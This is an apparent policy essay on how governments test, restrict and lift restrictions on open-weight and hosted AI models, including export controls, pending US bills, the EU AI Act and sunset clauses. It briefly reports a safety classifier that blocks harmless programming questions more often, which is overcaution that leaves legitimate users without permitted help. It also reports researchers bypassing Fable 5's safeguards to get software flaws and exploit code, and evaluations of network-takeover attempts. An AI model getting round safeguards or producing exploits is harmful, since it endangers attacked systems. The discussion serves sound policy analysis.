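OpenAI's tests of a deliberately harmful version of gpt-oss show that a developer can do this work before release. An outside body can also check the work, as METR did when it reviewed the method, although METR published its summary only in October 2025, more than two months after OpenAI released the weights.

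### Repeating the test after release

Publishing the weights gives outsiders the model itself, which even METR's staff at Anthropic cannot share. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the same test on the same file. Both sides in a lawsuit can compare a short digital fingerprint of the weights to confirm that their experts have identical copies. With a hosted model, the company may have replaced the disputed version by the time the case reaches court. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and an evaluator's expertise matter alongside access. Redaction matters less with open weights because a doubtful reader can easily repeat the test.

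Open testing also makes it easy to pick the most frightening result. Suppose 20 groups test a harmless model, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one reports a danger is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An official who saw only that report would be misled. Before relying on it, she should ask another group to repeat the test and find out how many similar tests found no danger.

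A result that other groups confirm could support a decision about hosting, government purchasing or the developer's next model.

### What a small or volunteer developer could afford

Staff time costs much more than computing in a serious evaluation. Fifty attempts by GLM-5.2 to take over the British institute's simulated network would cost about $2,300, at about $46 each. METR's work at Anthropic took about half a person-year, or around $160,000 at $300,000 a year per specialist. A company with $10 million in revenue could pay that, but a group of volunteers could not.

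Most such groups would have no obligations under the FRONTIER Act. Training a model past the Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $185 million at the chip prices used above. The press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the spending thresholds as a way to let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. It is less clear what the Act would require of a volunteer who fine-tunes someone else's very large model, but they might have to publish at least a report. If the original developer's evaluator had already tested modifications up to a set budget, the law could let later users rely on that result as long as they stayed within the budget. Small developers could then use the test for free, and large developers would have a reason to pay for a good one.

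The government could also do the testing itself. An unenacted bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a mandatory programme in the Energy Department to test the most powerful models before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update. A public laboratory could test small developers' models for free. But developers would have to queue, and volunteers would wait longest if officials dealt with the largest companies first.

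### When a foreign developer does not cooperate

A developer in Beijing can stop American or European evaluators from testing an unreleased model, but not once it has published the weights. METR tested DeepSeek's V3 and R1 in early 2025 without DeepSeek's involvement, and the American and British institutes have since tested several Chinese models. The EU's panel could also run its own tests on published weights and include the results in an alert.

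Outsiders still can't see how the developer trained the model, which data it used or what its own tests found. A government that treats this silence as a sign of danger, much as American courts sometimes hold withheld evidence against a party, would be relying on weak evidence. A Chinese company may refuse to cooperate because it wants to protect trade secrets or because its own government forbids it.

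The better approach is to require a test from someone within the government's jurisdiction. For example, the law could require an American cloud company to commission an evaluation of the weights of Moonshot's next model, including modified versions, before selling access to it. The first host to do so would pay for evidence that its competitors could use for free, so each host would have good reason to wait for another to go first. A government that wanted prompt results would probably have to split the bill among the hosts or pay for the test itself.

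## How a restriction is imposed, challenged and lifted

A bad test result stops a release only when an official or a judge acts on it. The clearest American example is a June 2026 Commerce Department order that took two of Anthropic's closed models away from all their users for almost three weeks. Officials relied on export-control law because Congress had not passed a law for blocking dangerous models. It still hasn't, though several bills and drafts would create one. The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission the power to block dangerous models.

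### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model.

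Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and he recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that his access ended at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had presented their evidence only verbally. Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

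Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such letters about chip sales to China, but had never sent one this broad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

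HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies two legal bases for the order. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a separate regulation requires licences where there is an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this regulation applies to a set list of countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country.

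A more basic doubt was whether the department had authority over access to hosted models. American rules treat a company as exporting controlled technology if it "releases" the technology to a foreigner inside the United States, but users of a hosted model never receive the weights. Harvard Law Review argues that answering a prompt is not a release, partly because the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that in January the House felt it had to pass a separate bill to cover remote access. He still finds the department's authority plausible, since some answers, such as help building attack tools, could themselves count as controlled technology.

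This doubt mostly disappears with open weights, because the weights are the technology. Suppose an American company planned to publish the weights of Larch-2, the imaginary open-weight model, and received such a letter the day before. Posting the file online would send it abroad. The developer could reply that the export rules exempt published software, but the government would answer that nobody had published Larch-2 yet. A day after the upload, the developer would have a much stronger claim to the exemption. An export order on open weights is therefore unlikely to work, legally or in practice, unless it arrives before release.

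### The evidence and the terms of return

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the method could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

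Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the reported technique added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but officials do not appear to have published any evidence against it. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* reports that a security researcher who saw the Amazon work considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak.

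Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that "is informed" letters do not require the review by other departments that licence applications get (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks. Asked who did the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without seeing the evaluation.

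The lack of published reasons also made the motive for the order hard to judge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Dean Ball said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The Cato Institute called the shortage of known facts a troubling sign for the rule of law.

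Officials relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

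By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and passed the blocked requests to an older model. It also blocked harmless programming questions more often. The company promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to tell them quickly about serious ways to bypass those safeguards. An open-weight developer could offer early access too, but it could not add a classifier to copies people had already downloaded.

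Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No statute required Anthropic to get approval. President Trump's June executive order only invites companies to share new models up to 30 days before release. But Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. The review is less voluntary as a result, because a company that refuses may receive a letter like the one sent to Anthropic.

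### Why courts rarely review export controls

A company that objects to a federal agency's order can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which is the default where a statute doesn't set its own procedure. The company has to persuade the judge that the order was unreasonable or unlawful. The judge can set the order aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means that the agency ignored important evidence or failed to explain its decision.

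The Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review. It also exempts them from most of that law's procedural rules, including the duty to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments. The usual justification is that officials may have to act quickly on secret intelligence, and that judges are poorly placed to assess threats from abroad.

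A company can still argue that an order violates the constitution or that the agency had no power to issue it. The second argument rarely succeeds. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that had challenged its place on the Entity List. The company had to show that officials had plainly exceeded a clear limit in the statute, and the court thought the company was unlikely to do so.

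Anthropic would have faced the same problem. It could have argued that using a model is not an export, but the word "release" is unclear enough that a judge might not have found the department plainly wrong. Its more natural complaint was that the evidence was thin, but the exemption largely keeps such complaints out of court.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to decide.

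The letter also had no end date and applied until the department replaced it. In the meantime, Anthropic could apply for licences through a government website. In practice, the company negotiated, with little prospect of a court ruling to strengthen its position. A better classifier may have been worth having, so the result wasn't necessarily bad. But a smaller developer with fewer lawyers and no contacts in Washington might have waited much longer.

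### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would set a timetable for much of what is now improvised. Under the U.S. House's July version, the Secretary of Commerce could respond to an imminent catastrophic risk by suspending all use of a model or only one way of providing it. The Secretary could, for example, forbid a company to publish the model's weights but let it sell hosted access.

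Suppose Larch-2 is large enough for the bill to cover it, and the Secretary wants to stop its release.

1. The Secretary first has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. She then issues a provisional order on 1 March, stating its preliminary basis and what would end it.
2. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. It can see the information the Secretary relied on, and she has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
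3. If the developer applies on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order ends by 15 April unless she replaces it with a final one.
4. A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and main reasons. It expires after 90 days unless she renews it.
5. The developer can now challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. Either side then has 30 days to appeal a judgment.

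The developer can also ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order if the developer has met its conditions or the imminent risk has passed.

This is far better than the June process because the developer gets reasons, evidence and deadlines. But the hearing takes place within the department, perhaps before an officer the Secretary chose, and "adequate evidence" sounds like a low standard. In federal contracting rules, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief. A court can then overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

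A bigger problem is that, except on constitutional claims, no court could review the order for up to 45 days, though the whole June dispute lasted only 18. If weights are speech, such a long wait for a judge's approval would be hard to defend.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The department could still send another letter like Lutnick's by citing a lesser danger, such as spying or ordinary hacking, and using export controls as before. The evidence against Fable 5 concerned a handful of apparently minor flaws, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The government could therefore face fewer procedural limits when the danger was smaller. The sponsors could fix this by making the procedure exclusive for all safety-related suspensions.

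An order restricting an open-weight model would cover fine-tuned copies as well as the original. It would bind the developer and anyone who knew about the order and acted with the developer, which might include a website that kept offering the file. It would probably not bind someone who had already downloaded a copy and was acting independently of the developer.

### Anthropic's draft and the objection to it

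Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block a model. The judge would sit in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim reports that the department would need to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either. The model would stay available until the judge ruled against it.

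Hashim mainly objects that the draft arguably makes a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. The draft would bar every other federal agency or official from suspending a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*). It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode concluded that getting a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder than under existing law.

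Anthropic first said that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After more criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) had said that courts should read any override of state law narrowly. Revising the wording would bring the draft closer to that position but would not change the department's burden in court.

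Calvin and Hashim are right that the draft would remove powers the government now has, but some of those powers should go. Lutnick stopped two models within hours, without public evidence or a real prospect of court review, and a law that kept that power unchanged would be a bad one. Before the June order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for both a government power to block dangerous models and protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

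The draft does much more for the second aim than the first. It could be dangerously slow for open weights, because a developer might upload a model while the department was still writing its petition. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, but they still expect evidence. A better version would require the developer to withhold the weights for a few days after the department filed its case, so that a judge could rule before they were released.

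### Orders, vetoes and permits in the other American drafts

The AI Kill Switch Act, also still a bill, would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Politico reports that the Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a company to slow or shut down a model. Unless the final text sets a different procedure, a company would challenge the order under the 1946 law and would have to show that the order was unreasonable.

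In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill, which would let the government stop the release of certain unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). They had not yet published a text or agreed how much power the government should have. If the company has to sue, it will probably carry more of the burden than under Anthropic's draft, whatever standard the senators choose.

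The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would create a veto power but not necessarily a permit requirement. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which is also not law, would require a permit.

If officials do nothing, a developer can publish under a veto once the time for objections runs out, but under a permit system it has to keep waiting, even if the office is simply short of staff. The permit system protects better against an irreversible release, but it needs a firm deadline, or a backlog would act as a ban.

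### The European Union's powers

In the EU, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce the model's risks, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these requests since August 2026. The AI Act calls such a measure a "request", but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

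Before imposing a restriction, the Commission can open a discussion with the developer and accept binding promises instead. Something similar happened with Fable 5, but without a statute providing for it. The Commission must give reasons and hear the developer, normally allowing at least ten working days for a reply, though in an emergency it can act before the hearing. The developer usually has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision, which meanwhile remains in force unless the court suspends it.

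For an open-weight model, the developer can easily obey a withdrawal by taking down its upload, but a recall is close to useless.

The Act has a separate procedure for removing a model from the systemic-risk class after the Commission has designated it. The developer can request a reassessment once six months have passed since the designation, and again six months after each refusal. Each request must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation.

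| Procedure and status | Who decides | Who has to prove what | Timing | Reasons owed | Challenge | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter; in force | Commerce Department | No proof before the order | Immediate; no end date | None in detail | Mostly constitutional or lack-of-power claims | New letter or a licence |
| FRONTIER Act; bill | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary shows "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Hearing decision within 30 days of a request | Written facts and main reasons for a final order | Federal court, after a final order | Request answered in 14 days |
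| Anthropic's draft; not law | Federal judge | Commerce proves its case without deference | Depends on the court | Detailed petition | Normally an appeal | Normally a request to the judge |
| AI Kill Switch Act; bill | Secretary of Homeland Security | By default, company shows the order is unreasonable | After a listed incident | By default, an explanation | By default, federal court | By default, a request to the Secretary |
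| Senate draft, September; not law | Federal government | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Federal court | Not settled |
| SAFE AI Act; discussion draft | Secretary of Commerce | Model has to meet safety standards | Before deployment | By default, an explanation | By default, federal court | By default, a new decision |
| AI Act; in force | European Commission | Commission justifies the measure | Normally ten working days to reply | Written reasons | EU General Court | New decision; designations after six months |

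### A wrongful block and a wrongful release

Officials can later lift an order that wrongly stopped a company from publishing weights, but they cannot get the weights back if they wrongly allowed publication. People who favour restriction infer from this that the developer should have to prove a model safe before release, or at least that the government should be able to act on incomplete evidence.

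A little arithmetic shows how much this argument can support. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm a block would prevent if it is, and *D* the cost of blocking it if it is harmless. Blocking is worthwhile on average when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, or *p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

Suppose publishing Larch-2 would cause $10 billion of damage if it is dangerous, and delaying a harmless release for six weeks would cost $20 million. A block is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 20 ÷ 10,020, or about 0.2%. If the developer instead only hosted Larch-2 and could switch it off after the first attack, limiting the damage to $200 million, the threshold would rise to 20 ÷ 220, or about 9%. Because nobody can recall published weights, much weaker evidence justifies delaying their release than for a hosted model.

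But the calculation also depends on how long the block lasts. If the government keeps the weights private for two years, at a cost of $1 billion, the threshold for the open release is 1 ÷ 11, again about 9%. Evidence that justifies a six-week pause may therefore be far too weak to justify a two-year ban.

Opponents of restriction also reply that lifting a wrongful block doesn't fully reverse its effects. More than 100 security experts argued in June that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*. If a hospital suffered an attack in those weeks that Mythos 5 would have helped prevent, restoring access afterwards did not undo the harm. Users and investors may not come back either. William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*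 that strict controls on products such as satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop their own. He thinks loose controls are dangerous too, and sees no clear right answer.

The public will blame an official who allows a disaster, but will rarely hear about a useful model she blocked. If she also needs little evidence to block a model, she will probably do so too often. Opponents therefore want the government to bear the burden of proof, preferably before an independent judge.

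Both sides have a point, so the government's burden of proof could reasonably grow with the length of the block. The government could stop an upload for a few weeks on reasonable suspicion, but should have to prove its case to a judge to extend the block. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this, though the judge would review the block late and defer heavily to the Secretary. A developer that had already given officials several weeks to test the weights could fairly expect a shorter pause.

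The June order fits the argument badly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were hosted models, so Anthropic could have monitored their use while CAISI checked the Amazon report, and switched them off if the danger proved real. An attacker might still have done lasting damage in those days, but the release itself was reversible. Six weeks later, Moonshot published K3's weights, which could not be reversed, and the government had no power over the company.

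## Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Facts about open-weight models go out of date within months, but a statute normally stays in force until somebody repeals it. A ban on publishing a dangerous ability could make sense in January and achieve almost nothing by July, if a foreign company has published the same ability in between. Legislators have four main ways to keep a restriction from outliving its reason:

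- a sunset clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it;
- a scheduled report, in which officials tell the legislature whether the rule still fits the facts;
- a delegated power, which lets an agency move a threshold without a new statute;
- a trigger, which ends the rule when a stated fact changes.

If nobody acts, a rule with a sunset clause ends, while a rule with only a reporting duty or a delegated power stays in force unchanged. A trigger usually takes effect only after an official confirms that the relevant fact has changed, so it can also fail if nobody acts.

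### The three-year override of state law

The best-known sunset clause in American AI policy limits Congress's power over the states. Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws don't want companies to have to follow different rules in each state. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) reports opponents' warning that an override could block state protections before Congress creates stronger ones. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The order could not cancel state laws, but it did put pressure on the states.

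The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, would stop states from regulating the development of AI models. This ban would end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The draft's provisions on safety plans, incident reports and outside audits would expire the same day, but its whistleblower protections would not.

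It makes sense for the override of state laws and the federal audits to expire together. If Congress did nothing, developers would face any state laws still on the books and people who want strong safety rules would lose the audits, so both sides would have a reason to negotiate a renewal.

The draft treats open weights oddly. It defines development as what happens before a model becomes available to others, including deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would keep the power to regulate distribution. A state therefore could not require a safety test before the release of Larch-2, the imaginary open-weight model, but it could apparently ban the upload altogether, which would restrict publication far more than a test would.

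The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, drops the expiry date for its override of state law. The July text from the U.S. House would permanently bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. "New" could mean that existing state duties survive, but *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. If the federal rules proved too weak, states could not replace them until Congress passed another law.

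### Reports and movable thresholds

California's SB 53, which is in force, has no expiry date. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, though legislators can ignore its recommendations. The first are due by 1 January 2027.

A yearly report is more useful when the law also has an expiry date, because legislators then have to vote if they want to keep the law. If Congress enacted the Great American AI Act draft on 1 March 2027, the first recommendations on its definitions would be due by January 2028. By the expiry date in March 2030, Congress should have received three such reports, and each large developer should have gone through about four rounds of audits. Together, the reports and audits would provide enough evidence for a serious debate about renewal.

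The EU's AI Act has no expiry date either. Under Article 112, the European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It must evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. If training methods kept improving about 2.5-fold a year, the rate Moonshot reported for Kimi K3, the computation needed for the same ability would fall to about a thirty-ninth over the four years between evaluations (2.5⁴ ≈ 39).

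The Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations without waiting for those evaluations. It does this through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects, normally within three months. This power lasts five years, until August 2029, and then renews automatically unless either institution objects, whereas a power under an American sunset clause expires unless lawmakers renew it.

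The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official adjust its thresholds too, but only upwards. The official would have to review them at least every two years, and any increase would need at least 180 days' notice. Raising the thresholds would work well if cheaper chips brought harmless models under the law, but it would not help if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computation. The official could report that problem but not correct it. The AI Kill Switch Act, also still a bill, is more flexible because the Secretary of Homeland Security would update its definitions every year.

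### Export controls that can end

American export rules have a category, the 0Y521 series, for technology that officials want to control quickly, before they have settled on a permanent entry on the control list. A company generally needs a licence to send an item in the series anywhere except Canada. After one year the item drops to the lightest level of control, unless the Commerce Department gives it a permanent entry or extends the temporary one. The department can normally extend the control twice, for a year each time, if the United States has asked its allies to adopt the same control. Any further extension requires a senior official to find that national security or foreign policy demands it.

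In January 2020 the department used the series to control software that helps train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. It then renewed the control at least twice, extending it from one year to at least three. Officials could use the series for a new kind of AI software, though probably not for weights that were already published.

A separate procedure can remove an export control when a comparable foreign product is available. It applies only to controls imposed for national security. An exporter has to show that the controlled country can actually get the product from a source outside the United States, that its quality is comparable, and that there is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.

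In 2015 the department used this procedure to lift export controls on some chip-etching machines, allowing their sale to China. A trade association had argued that a Chinese manufacturer already made comparable machines, and the department agreed. In 2023 it imposed new controls on certain advanced etching machines, so lifting a control need not prevent a narrower one later.

Open weights would easily meet most of these conditions. One upload can supply every user in the world. The dispute would be about quality, because judgments of quality can depend on the test used. The president can also keep a control for up to 18 months while American diplomats try to persuade the foreign government to restrict the product, but this would be largely futile once the weights were public.

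The export rule on closed weights that the department abandoned in 2025 also had a trigger: it stopped applying to any model weaker than the best open one. Other triggers depend on legislators. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill summarised by Steptoe, would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on safety review, workers and energy costs. The moratorium could last indefinitely, because Congress might never pass those laws.

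### A 12-month ban overtaken after six months

Suppose that on 1 January the US government bars American developers from publishing any model that can write working attacks on hospital software. The ban lasts 12 months. Larch-2 has this ability, so its developer keeps the weights private. On 1 July a company in Beijing publishes an equally capable model, which anyone can download.

For the first six months, the ban prevents $40 million of damage a month and costs $10 million a month, because hospitals, researchers and the developer cannot use Larch-2 freely. After 1 July, criminals can use the Beijing model instead, so the ban prevents only $2 million of damage a month but still costs $10 million. The remaining $2 million is perhaps due to a few careless criminals who would try Larch-2 but not look for a foreign model.

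| Net benefit in millions of dollars | January–June | July–December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban runs for 12 months | 6 × (40 − 10) = 180 | 6 × (2 − 10) = −48 | 132 |
| Trigger ends the ban on 31 July | 180 | 1 × (2 − 10) = −8 | 172 |

The ban is worthwhile overall, with a gain of $132 million, because it gives hospitals six months to repair their software. But the rest of the term does more harm than good, and a trigger that gave officials a month to test the foreign model would save $40 million. Two routine one-year renewals would cost $96 million each and turn the original gain into a loss of $60 million.

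Officials could also be wrong about the Beijing model. If they lifted the ban on 31 July and the foreign model was in fact much weaker, the public would lose five months of real protection, worth 5 × 30 = $150 million. If they were right, lifting it would gain 5 × 8 = $40 million. With *q* as the chance that the models really match, lifting the ban is worthwhile when

*q* × 40 > (1 − *q*) × 150, or *q* > 150/190, about 79%

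A trigger should therefore require good evidence from independent tests, including tests of modified versions. A developer's press release about a foreign rival would not be enough.

This situation is likely to be common, since open models usually trail closed ones by less than a year. The FRONTIER Act would not clearly deal with it. Larch-2's developer could ask the Secretary of Commerce to lift an emergency order, but the bill's exclusion for public information does not cover what another foundation model provides. The Secretary could renew the order any number of times, for 90 days each time. Each renewal would at least need a new written finding based on the facts at that date, and Congress would receive a copy.

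### Do legislators reconsider, or just renew?

American states have the longest experience with sunset laws. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and 35 other states followed within a few years. Most of these laws set end dates for state agencies, so that legislators had to review each agency before renewing it. About a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws by 1990, according to a survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney. The reviews took a lot of staff time and often closed only minor agencies.

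Texas kept its sunset system and gave a permanent commission the staff to run it. Since 1977, more than 500 reviews have led the state to abolish about 40 agencies and merge or transfer about 50 more. Fewer than one review in five therefore ended an agency as a separate body, though many of the others changed how an agency worked. This is decent evidence that a sunset clause can prompt real reconsideration when someone is assigned to prepare it. However, an agency differs from a restriction on publishing, and its employees give legislators an extra reason to keep it.

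In 2001 Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two let investigators demand business records, and Congress renewed it several times with few changes. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the provision came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date gave critics a vote they might not otherwise have got, but they won it because Snowden had revealed what the government had kept secret.

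Renewal is most routine when one person can do it. A national emergency declared by the president ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. They have also kept renewing a 2019 emergency that gives the Commerce Department its power over foreign technology in American supply chains. The department might use that power against websites that host Chinese models.

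These cases suggest that an expiry date works best when legislators have to vote and somebody independent has gathered evidence for them. They do not measure how often expiry dates work in general. Legislators tend to put them on their most controversial laws, which they would probably have revisited more often anyway.

### The case against expiry dates

An expiry date makes planning harder. A developer deciding in 2029 whether to release a model in late 2030 would not know which rules would apply. A permanent law doesn't remove this uncertainty, because Congress can amend it at any time. With an expiry date, companies at least know when the rules might change.

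Lobbying is a more serious problem. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015, so companies that wanted it had to keep asking for it. The law professor Rebecca Kysar has argued that temporary laws give legislators repeated chances to extract support from interest groups. Lobbyists work on permanent laws too, but expiry dates favour those who can afford to return every few years. Nvidia and Anthropic can do that more easily than a hospital that runs a free model or a volunteer who modifies one.

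Deadlock can let a law expire even when most legislators want to keep it. A 2015 statute that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, although nobody had shown that companies should share less, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it temporarily. The Great American AI Act draft would extend the statute to 2035, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

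A restriction can continue after its statute expires. The main American export-control statute expired in 2001, and Congress did not replace it until 2018. In the meantime, presidents kept the controls in force by declaring and renewing a national emergency, with less involvement from Congress than before. The 2018 replacement has no expiry date.

Even a brief lapse in a ban on publishing certain open-weight models would matter, because developers could upload the weights during the gap and renewing the ban would not bring them back. Little was lost when the surveillance provisions lapsed for a day or two in June 2015, because Congress could restore them. The best safeguard is to build a short extension into the law. For example, a ban could continue for 60 days after its expiry date if a renewal bill were already before Congress, and then end permanently unless Congress had voted to renew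 it. This would guard against an accidental lapse without letting inaction keep the ban in place for years.

### Measures with no expiry date

| Measure and status | End date | Scheduled review or trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act; discussion draft | Three years for the override, safety plans and audits | Yearly recommendations from January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act; bill | None for the override; 90 days for final emergency orders | Thresholds reviewed every two years, but they can only rise |
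| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act; bill | None for the ban in the sponsors' summary | Pause on other advanced AI ends once a new agency has set rules |
| SB 53; in force | None | Yearly recommendations from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act; in force | None | Evaluation by August 2029; Commission can move the threshold |
| 0Y521 export controls; in force | One year, with extensions | Permanent entry, extension or release |
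| "Is informed" letter; legal power in force | None required | None |
| Entity List; in force | None | A listed company can ask for removal |
| Draft Chinese export list; registration required meanwhile | No date for registration | Registration ends when the final list takes effect |

The "is informed" letter is the clearest case of a restriction with neither an end date nor a required review. The Commerce Department lifted its June order against Anthropic after 18 days, but no rule required it to reconsider the order by any date. November's rule on remote access to advanced chips is an "interim final rule", which, despite its name, stays in force under American administrative law until the agency changes it.

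Montana's Right to Compute Act has no expiry date or scheduled review. It also does not require a state agency that has justified a restriction to check a year later whether its reasons still hold.
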